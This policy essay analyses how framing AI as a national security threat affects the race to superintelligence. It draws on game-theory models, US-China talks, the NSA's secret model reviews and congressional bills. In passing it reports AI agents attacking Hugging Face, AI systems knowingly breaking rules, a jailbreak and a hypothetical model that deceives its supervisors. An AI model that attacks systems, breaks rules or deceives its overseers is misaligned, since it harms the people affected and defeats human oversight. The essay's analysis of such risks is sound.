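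The sample probably overstates how worried security officials are in general. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others. It sent 350 invitations, and 93% of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which partnered on the project and helped fund it, also backs a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The answers may still be sincere, but they don't show that 61% of Pentagon officials would say the same.

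Timing may have had the opposite effect. The survey closed on 15 July, shortly before OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. The same people might have been more worried a month later.

### From concern to action

The survey cannot show that a security framing persuaded the practitioners, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not test different messages and most respondents had worked in national security for years. But it helps show what people in that field do about a danger they already take seriously.

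A short political horizon is a poor explanation for this group's inaction. Their median forecast for human-level AI was 2032, which falls within the next presidential term, and most of them were not politicians facing re-election. Yet they were almost evenly split between speed and safety. An official can be very worried about AI and still want to move quickly, believing that a rival would otherwise build it first. The Pentagon took this position in its January 2026 AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

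Public concern may not lead to much action either. In surveys from the 1980s, many people expected a nuclear war but few did anything about it, and voters give up nothing by choosing stricter AI rules in a poll. A better test would be whether they punished a politician who opposed such rules, or accepted higher taxes to pay for enforcing them.

Polls could still influence officials who misjudge public opinion. Gilens and colleagues suggest that state legislators misjudge it on disaster prevention. Politicians who oppose AI regulation often argue that regulation would let China win, and some may assume that voters agree. If so, showing legislators the trade-off polls might change more of their votes than a frightening speech would.

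The practitioners saw the main obstacles in government. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% named the speed of response and 48% named laws and regulations. Several wrote that no procedure existed for turning a warning sign into a decision. The practitioners also rated international coordination the least effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, although 61% supported arms control agreements for AI-enabled weapons.

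McGillen found that people were more willing to support action when they believed the government could do something useful. Many of these practitioners were already alarmed but doubted that their institutions could respond in time. A more alarming message would do little to reduce that doubt, but a tested plan for shutting down a dangerous system might reduce it.

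## Whether a security framing pushes states toward racing

A security framing can make officials more afraid of an AI catastrophe and more afraid of falling behind a rival. Whether it leads a government to race depends on which fear grows more, and on how the government expects its rival to behave.

### A simple model of the choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the choice. A state that holds back is more likely to fall behind, and a state that races is more likely to cause a catastrophe. It races if

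(added chance of falling behind × loss from falling behind) > (added chance of catastrophe × loss from catastrophe).

Suppose holding back adds 0.4 to a state's chance of falling behind, a loss of 10 units, while racing adds 0.05 to the chance of a catastrophe, a loss of 100. The state holds back, because the expected loss is 4 from holding back and 5 from racing. Then a campaign to treat AI as a security threat doubles the loss that officials assign to a catastrophe but quadruples the loss they assign to falling behind. The expected loss is now 16 from holding back and 10 from racing, so the state races, even though its officials consider a catastrophe twice as bad as before.

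Whether the state races depends on how bad falling behind seems relative to catastrophe. With these probabilities, it races if falling behind seems more than an eighth as bad. A campaign that made both seem twice as bad would not change the state's choice, but one that did this only for catastrophe would give it a much stronger reason to hold back.

An agreement with the rival reduces the added chance of falling behind, because the state loses less ground by waiting if the rival also holds back and can prove it. After the campaign, an agreement that cut this chance from 0.4 to 0.2 would be enough to stop the race (8 against 10). But if the rival's government hears the campaign and speeds up, the chance might rise to 0.6, and the state would then race even with the original losses (6 against 5).

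### When holding back serves a state's own interest

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) imagine American officials who are about to build superintelligence and see a 10% chance of losing control of it. The officials also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they wait. They consider Chinese military dominance as bad as human extinction, so they go ahead. But they would wait if they thought extinction more than twice as bad, assuming that China building superintelligence would certainly lead to Chinese dominance.

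People in earlier arms races disagreed about whether losing to a rival was worse than risking catastrophe. Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton later said that Nazi slavery would have been better than taking that chance with mankind. In the Cold War, others took the opposite view, saying "Better dead than Red". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect similar reasoning in an AI race, where officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

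Katzke and Futerman think that well-informed, self-interested states would avoid a race. They grant Aschenbrenner's assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes racing more dangerous. A rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A leap in capability big enough to defeat every other military would leave little time to learn to control the system. Whoever controlled it could also overpower the rest of the United States, so victory might end the democracy that the race's supporters want to protect.

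They call the resulting situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each does best by matching the other, as in the earlier example of two powers with a dangerous technology. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be greater than one in two. Talk about the rewards of winning can therefore make cooperation harder, even when both states would still prefer it.

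Inspections could provide some of that trust, but inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be a fairly small problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would look different from civilian AI and could use separate data centres. Their argument was more plausible when they made it in December 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. An inspector would have trouble telling a company that uses such agents to write ordinary software from one that uses them to develop more capable AI.

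*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must seem before a state would rather join a moratorium than race. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while a state that pauses and wins has no chance of causing one.

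A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and it pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). L is the state's chance of losing if both states make the same choice, and s, the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, is 0.85. B measures how much racing improves a state's chances. It equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about the technology. For two evenly matched states, the formulas give these thresholds.

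| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if they set C below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did. These thresholds are low for human extinction, which most people would consider far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. Officials who race anyway presumably doubt the 15% figure or give extinction less than its full weight.

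The results change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, and both put C at 2. With the first row's settings, the leader pauses and the laggard races, because cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. The laggard's racing is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to work on safety. But the leader's pause would still be worthwhile, since it would cut the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%.

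The model's main weakness is how it defines a pause. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe, whereas a real moratorium might end before anyone had solved the control problem. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium. The researchers acknowledge that the model treats each country as a single player and so leaves out short political horizons.

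### What governments and companies did

Roussel and colleagues see signs that governments have taken the potential harm from losing control of AI more seriously since 2023. The early evidence fits this well, but the actions of governments and companies after 2024 were mixed.

| Date | Event | What its authors wanted to protect | What they named as the threat | Effect on the speed of development |
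| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Statement on extinction risk | Humanity | AI itself | None directly, though testing followed |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute | The British public and national security | Mainly criminal and hostile uses of AI | None directly |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | American security and dominance in AI | Foreign rivals, and rules that slow American companies | Faster |
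| September 2026 | AI companies call for a slower pace | Society, and the lead of democratic countries | AI that people cannot control, and authoritarian states that build it first | Slower if companies carry it out |
| September and November 2026 | US-China talks | Both countries | Serious AI incidents | No limit on speed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays a training run | As in September | As in September | Slightly slower |

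In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of researchers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. That October, President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the federal government. In November, 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI in a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, and Britain set up its AI Safety Institute.

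These warnings probably helped, although the sudden success of ChatGPT had already made governments pay attention to AI. None of the measures limited how fast companies could build more powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed a March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused. Treating AI as a threat to humanity led to tests and new institutions much more readily than to restraint.

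Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on issues such as bias. This shifted attention toward misuse, but the institute kept studying systems that escape human control. Rendall and colleagues cite its report on a July 2026 incident as part of the evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules. The government was promoting AI investment at the time, mainly for economic growth, and the new name does not seem to have made it keener to race.

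The American change was much sharper. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July, his administration published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in which it promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and aimed for global dominance in AI. It also proposed research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks. Officials evidently took some of the dangers seriously, but they did not want precautions to slow American companies down.

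Fourteen months later, several of those companies asked to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons. He said AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and thought a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

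Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check what a company is doing but does not by itself slow development. The second step needed help from governments, partly because competition law may forbid rival companies to agree on how fast to develop products.

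The White House responded on 29 September with a voluntary accord in which six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the event, Vice President Vance said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*), a term that sounds more like a prize than a threat.

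Yet the same administration had just agreed with China to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in late September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. When the leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, although no written statement from the talks included this.

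A channel like this could prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, and it gives both governments some practice cooperating on AI. In the model's terms, though, it barely changes the added chance of falling behind, because neither government has promised to hold back.

The clearest example of a leading company slowing itself down was Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which it disclosed on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay was at least six weeks, but smaller research projects continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

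Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), combines the two framings. It proposes a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It also rejects a complete halt, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and supports continued limits on chip exports to China. Lifland thinks this leaves too little time. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious.

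### The language of the race

Abiri, a legal scholar, examines how officials and companies use the fear of a rival to argue against regulation. Abiri collects their statements, mainly from the United States and China, accepts national security as the goal, and asks whether removing safety rules would achieve it. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, for example, Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but it did not become law. Supporters said the country needed the ban to avoid losing an arms race.

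Abiri argues that deregulation would not deliver the lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security that its supporters promise. Any lead may be short, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can help innovation by attracting investment and reducing uncertainty for companies. On security, Abiri thinks deregulation would soon make cyberattacks and disinformation easier, later make biological weapons accessible to more people, and eventually lead countries to deploy AI systems they could not control.

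The first argument is the strongest, though a hawk could use it to argue against slowing down: if a lead disappears within months, a country that slows down may lose it almost at once. The second relies heavily on research into environmental regulation, which may be a poor guide to AI. Abiri's collection of statements shows that people cite the race to argue against regulation, but some of them would probably have opposed regulation anyway.

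*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* analyzed official documents from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, Biden's order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It linked terms that appeared within 15 words of each other and removed most pairs that appeared together only because both terms were common. It then measured which terms had the most links, which were connected to other well-connected terms, and which were most closely associated with safety.

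| | United States | European Union | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Term with the most links | Risk | High-risk | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security |
| Terms best connected to other central terms | Education, employment, finance | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Generated content, labelling |
| Terms closest to safety | Robustness, reliability | Health, security | Stability, testing |

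None of the leading terms in the three sets of documents refers to a rival or a race. This is some evidence that competition does not dominate everything governments write about AI. But the documents are largely rules and governance frameworks, and a collection of defence strategies and speeches might have very different leading terms. The American set also includes Biden's order, which was no longer in force after January 2025.

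The study's main conclusion is that governments can use the same words while regulating different things, which makes it harder for them to coordinate. The United States and China have agreed to say "super intelligence" and to report incidents, but China might count a chatbot that spread political rumours as an incident when the United States would not. An agreement to slow down would need much more precise terms than either government has offered so far.

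### The case that falling behind is the greater danger

Supporters of an American lead in AI think their critics underestimate what China could do if it led instead. Vance said in Paris that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces, spy on people and spread propaganda. A government with far better AI could do all this on a much larger scale, and Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a totalitarian regime permanent. If so, losing the race could be irreversible, as extinction is, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a small loss by comparison.

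They also doubt that American restraint would bring Chinese restraint. Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026, and Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, had argued similarly in October 2025, after public figures called for a ban on superintelligence. He pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with investments of more than $53 billion. He wrote that a ban in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

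Racing might make a catastrophe less likely. Suppose a hurried American project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, a careful American one 5%, and a Chinese one 20%. Suppose also that the United States has an 80% chance of finishing first if it races and a 40% chance if it holds back. The total risk is then 12% if it races and 14% if it holds back, so a government that cared only about humanity's survival would race. But if a Chinese project were only as dangerous as a hurried American one, the total risk would be 10% with racing and 8% with holding back, so holding back would be safer.

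A lot therefore depends on how carefully China would proceed, and on whether it is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues do not think it has shown clear signs of racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as saying that the story of such a race was created and promoted almost entirely by people linked to the United States. Alibaba's plan is weak evidence that China is racing, since a company's ambitions may differ from its government's. But the lack of clear public signs is also weak evidence, since a government would have strong reasons to hide such a programme.

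Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what it would gain from a lead in AI. A slightly better model does not obviously bring military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, minerals and allies. If AI became powerful enough to make these unimportant, there would be less reason to assume that the United States could still control it. Bauschard's objection is strong if the lead is small, but Aschenbrenner expects a sudden leap, in which case the United States could lose both the race and control of the technology.

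### Commerce, rivalry and framing

Framing may have little to do with racing. AI companies compete for customers, investors and staff, and the United States and China would be rivals whatever anyone said about AI. The companies whose chief executives signed the extinction statement in 2023 kept building more powerful models. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a slowdown, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for potentially record-breaking share sales.

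Chip exports also support this explanation. A government that saw the race as a matter of national survival would presumably keep its best chips from its rival. Yet the Trump administration repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. It also suggests that officials can cite a race as a reason to avoid regulation without letting it stop chip sales.

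The events of September 2026 are harder to explain this way. Leading companies asked for a slower pace, and OpenAI put off its share sale for the year while it worked on safety. Trump pushed back and talked about beating China, though an administration serving only the companies' commercial interests might have welcomed the request. This is only one case, and the industry was not united. A month earlier, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals. Companies that sell chips and build data centres also gain from faster development, whatever the laboratories want.

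Still, the episode suggests that a national framing can keep influencing policy after some of its promoters abandon it. Companies had spent years telling politicians that regulation would help China, and when some of them changed their minds, anyone who wanted to reject a slowdown could still use the argument. Commerce probably explains most of why companies began to race, but the national framing does more to explain why the American government did not help them slow down when they asked.

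A national framing does not always favour speed, however. The Commerce Department cited national security when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and fear of dangerous incidents helped bring American and Chinese officials into talks. In both cases, officials worried about what the technology might do as well as who would build it first. But those measures dealt with releases and emergencies, and left companies in both countries free to keep training more powerful models.

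## Whether security measures outlast governments, and what they cost in openness

A security framing overcomes short political horizons only if its measures outlast the officials who adopted them. American nuclear programmes have survived changes of government for decades, but AI policy has faced only one comparable test, in January 2025, when Joe Biden handed over to Donald Trump, who had promised during the campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

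### The transition of January 2025

| Measure | Legal form | What happened under Trump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Presidential order | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | Presidential memorandum | Stayed in force until June 2026, then gave way to one that favours faster adoption |
| Chip export controls, from October 2022 | Commerce Department rules under a 2018 law | Newest rule cancelled in May 2025, older ones kept but loosened |
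| AI Safety Institute, announced November 2023 | Commerce Department office with no law of its own | Renamed in June 2025, still testing models |

Biden's executive order was the first measure to be revoked, even though its main demand on companies relied on a security law. The order used the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, to make developers report their safety tests.

The memorandum lasted more than sixteen months longer. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* records that it applied mainly to the government itself. Few voters are likely to have heard of it. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells security agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift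 in priority from cautious governance to speed.

Some of the caution survived. Agencies must still choose AI systems that people can control, and they had 120 days to propose standard ways of testing them. They must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. This protects soldiers from being cut off by a supplier during an operation, but it also means that a company that found its model behaving dangerously could not simply turn off the military's version.

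Chip policy changed purpose too. A week before leaving office, Biden's officials issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports country by country and would have created a category of export control for model weights. Trump's officials cancelled it in May 2025 because they thought it "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* They promised a replacement, but its form and timing were unclear, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The older limits on sales to China remained, with exceptions such as the one for Nvidia's H200 chips. The administration also started a programme to promote AI exports. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) fear that it will approve deals companies would have made anyway.

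Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported in June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name dropped "safety", but the center kept much of the institute's work. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test models before release since 2024, and many other laboratories agreed to do the same in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

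Security measures lasted somewhat better than the executive order, but the security label may not be the reason. CAISI was a civilian office and lasted as well as any of them. The chip controls had a statute and an enforcement staff behind them, while the executive order was a target in the election campaign. Four measures and one change of president are too few to separate these explanations. The measures' survival also did less for safety than it might seem, because the memorandum and the chip controls ended up serving a government that wanted faster AI development.

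Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, recalls that the White House dismissed security risks from AI for months and changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that some tasks in the order Trump signed that June resemble tasks in the one he had revoked. This seems to fit Aschenbrenner's prediction that governments act late better than the idea that an institution kept a long-term view from one president to the next.

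### A voluntary review with secret rules

By October 2026, outsiders could not tell which models the American government was reviewing before release. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article, Conner (2026) found it equally unclear who had seen the rules and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

The review began with Trump's order of 2 June, and Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes how it works. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, uses a classified method to measure a model's hacking ability and decides whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer gives the government 30 days with the model before passing it to "trusted partners". Officials had planned on 90 days, but the industry objected.

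The order does not define a trusted partner, and it sets no deadline for releasing the model to the public. Just Security's article warns that officials and a few large developers could keep a model within a favoured group indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that a developer can refuse to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find every danger.

The review is also narrow. A model that was very good at deceiving its supervisors but only average at hacking might never qualify for it, even though it could be more likely to cause a loss of control.

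The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but refused to publish it. Conner had already criticized the lack of public rules in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. Without them, he argues, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election, or hold back a model to help a competitor. He has no evidence that they have done either, though nobody outside the government can check, and he accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

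Conservatives have a similar worry. The James Madison Institute warned in May that any regulatory chokepoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. This is close to Leicht's claim that security control of AI would be very hard to reverse. The 2025 transition suggests how both fears could be right, since a new president can drop a predecessor's precautions in a day and keep the powers that went with them.

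### Nineteen days without Fable

The order explicitly claimed no power to require a licence for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter requiring a licence before foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic then withdrew both models from everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the letter.

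Few civilian regulators could act so fast. If the jailbreak had let criminals attack hospitals, a letter that took effect the same day would have been far more useful than a hearing six months later. The restriction was also temporary, as Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after nineteen days.

However, the legal basis was weak. Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, yet the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export only if the technology is "released". According to a Harvard Law Review essay, Fable probably wasn't released to its users in this sense, because they see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce itself decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not enough to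 count as a release.

Commerce could answer that a rival can train a copy of a model on enough of its answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Such reconstruction is possible but laborious, and the regulations do not treat sharing the runnable version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Commerce might have had a stronger case if it could have used the category for model weights, but the administration had cancelled the rule that would have created it.

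A company sued on 23 June, but the restriction ended eight days later. When a measure ends before a court can rule on it, the next developer still doesn't know whether it was lawful. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) found that some people in the industry wanted a return to regulation like Biden's, which had at least been public.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for a letter of its own. It released the model widely only after the administration agreed in July. Conner concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several models and describes this as "like a secret regulatory regime".

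If he is right, the government has held back dangerous AI that the public doesn't know about, which is good news for anyone worried about catastrophe. Obscurity may also have protected the 2024 memorandum from campaign politics. But secrecy makes the reviews easier to abandon, because voters cannot reward prevention they never hear about, and a president who quietly ended them would face no protest.

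### The pause in cryptography research

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps messages and payments secure on the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and newer standards, built to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

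The statement did not mention a pause. The next day, a Reuters article carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's since November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

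The NSA is considering permanent rules under which AI industry researchers would need security clearances to work on sensitive cryptography, the agency would see any important code-breaking result first, and companies would limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

Clearances would exclude many of the people best able to find mistakes. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. Critics had raised a similar problem with the June order. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* argues that most laboratory employees lack clearance, so they may not know how the government reviews the models they build.

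Outside experts matter because AI can produce results faster than people can check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which discusses earlier findings, explains that some attacks are easy to verify because anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the secret key. A method that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to judge. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts still have to decide whether the theorem means what its author thinks it means.

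The NSA has many mathematicians, so it can replace more of this scrutiny than another agency could. VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models properly. But the NSA also breaks codes, so if it hears about a weakness first, it might be tempted to exploit the weakness for a while before warning anyone. In this case it warned the public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected.

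### Findings too dangerous to publish

Defenders of secrecy think some knowledge should not circulate, no matter how useful outside criticism might be. A thief could use a working attack on common encryption the day it appeared, while banks and hospitals would need months or years to replace their systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. VandeHei, who had just described a secret regulatory regime, thought the government was handling the problem smartly and proactively.

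The companies partly agree, and have restricted access to their findings and are not publishing their methods. But they argue that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

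The case for withholding a method is much stronger than the case for stopping research. Withholding a known attack gives defenders time, but stopping research also prevents them from learning about the next weakness while researchers elsewhere keep looking. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, a discovery might stay exclusive for about three months, but Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems to safer standards. A few months' protection would still help, but it would not justify stopping research.

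The argument also applies to other knowledge that could lead to catastrophe, such as how to get a model to help design a disease. It does much less to explain why the administration withheld the framework for reviewing models. Nobody could break a code or make a weapon by learning which models the rules cover, how a developer can appeal or how many models the government has blocked. Similarly, the Congressional Budget Office publishes the cost of American nuclear forces without revealing how to build a warhead.

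Keeping a test secret can even be useful, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* accepts that a classified assessment might determine which models get a closer look, but argues that it should be used alongside incident reports, tests for dangerous abilities, and checks on changes developers make after training.

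### The bills before Congress

In September 2026 a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding federal standards and for independent, transparent evaluations of advanced AI. The letter, published by the pro-regulation advocacy group ARI (2026), cites risks to national security as well as to humanity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which promotes *Superintelligence Strategy*, also signed, so at least some supporters of a security framing want public rules too.

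By December, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsor | How it would control developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
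| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before a company can release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Under MONITOR, however, developers could read the rules and Congress could question the people who apply them. SAFE AI comes closest to addressing the danger that the NSA's review overlooks, because evaluators inside a company could examine a model before anyone planned to release it, and limits on growth would apply to training. FRONTIER requires the least, which may make it easier to pass.

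FRONTIER has also changed since July, when three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the first version. That version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The public argument over overriding state laws gave critics a chance to object, a chance nobody outside the administration had with the framework.

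Congress is slow, though not always. The first FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. But in mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

A statute on AI safety takes longer to put in place than an executive order, but it might be in force for more years overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new president takes office every four years for twenty years, and each has a 30% chance of cancelling the order and a 5% chance of getting the statute repealed. The order starts today, and the statute takes three years to pass and come into force. On average, the order is in force for about 11 of the twenty years and the statute for about 15. But the statute has no effect in the first three years, so it is the worse choice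 if the catastrophe is most likely to happen soon.

Statutes can also weaken without being repealed. The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk survived the change of president, but it never had its own funding. All three bills would put the new regulator inside a department whose secretary answers to the president, so an unwilling administration could appoint a regulator who rarely blocked anything. It would at least have to do so in public, and state laws would remain.

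Congress could write a fast emergency power into law instead of leaving presidents to improvise one. Conner suggests letting the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Under rules like these, Commerce could still have stopped Fable in a day, but it would have had to give and defend its reasons.

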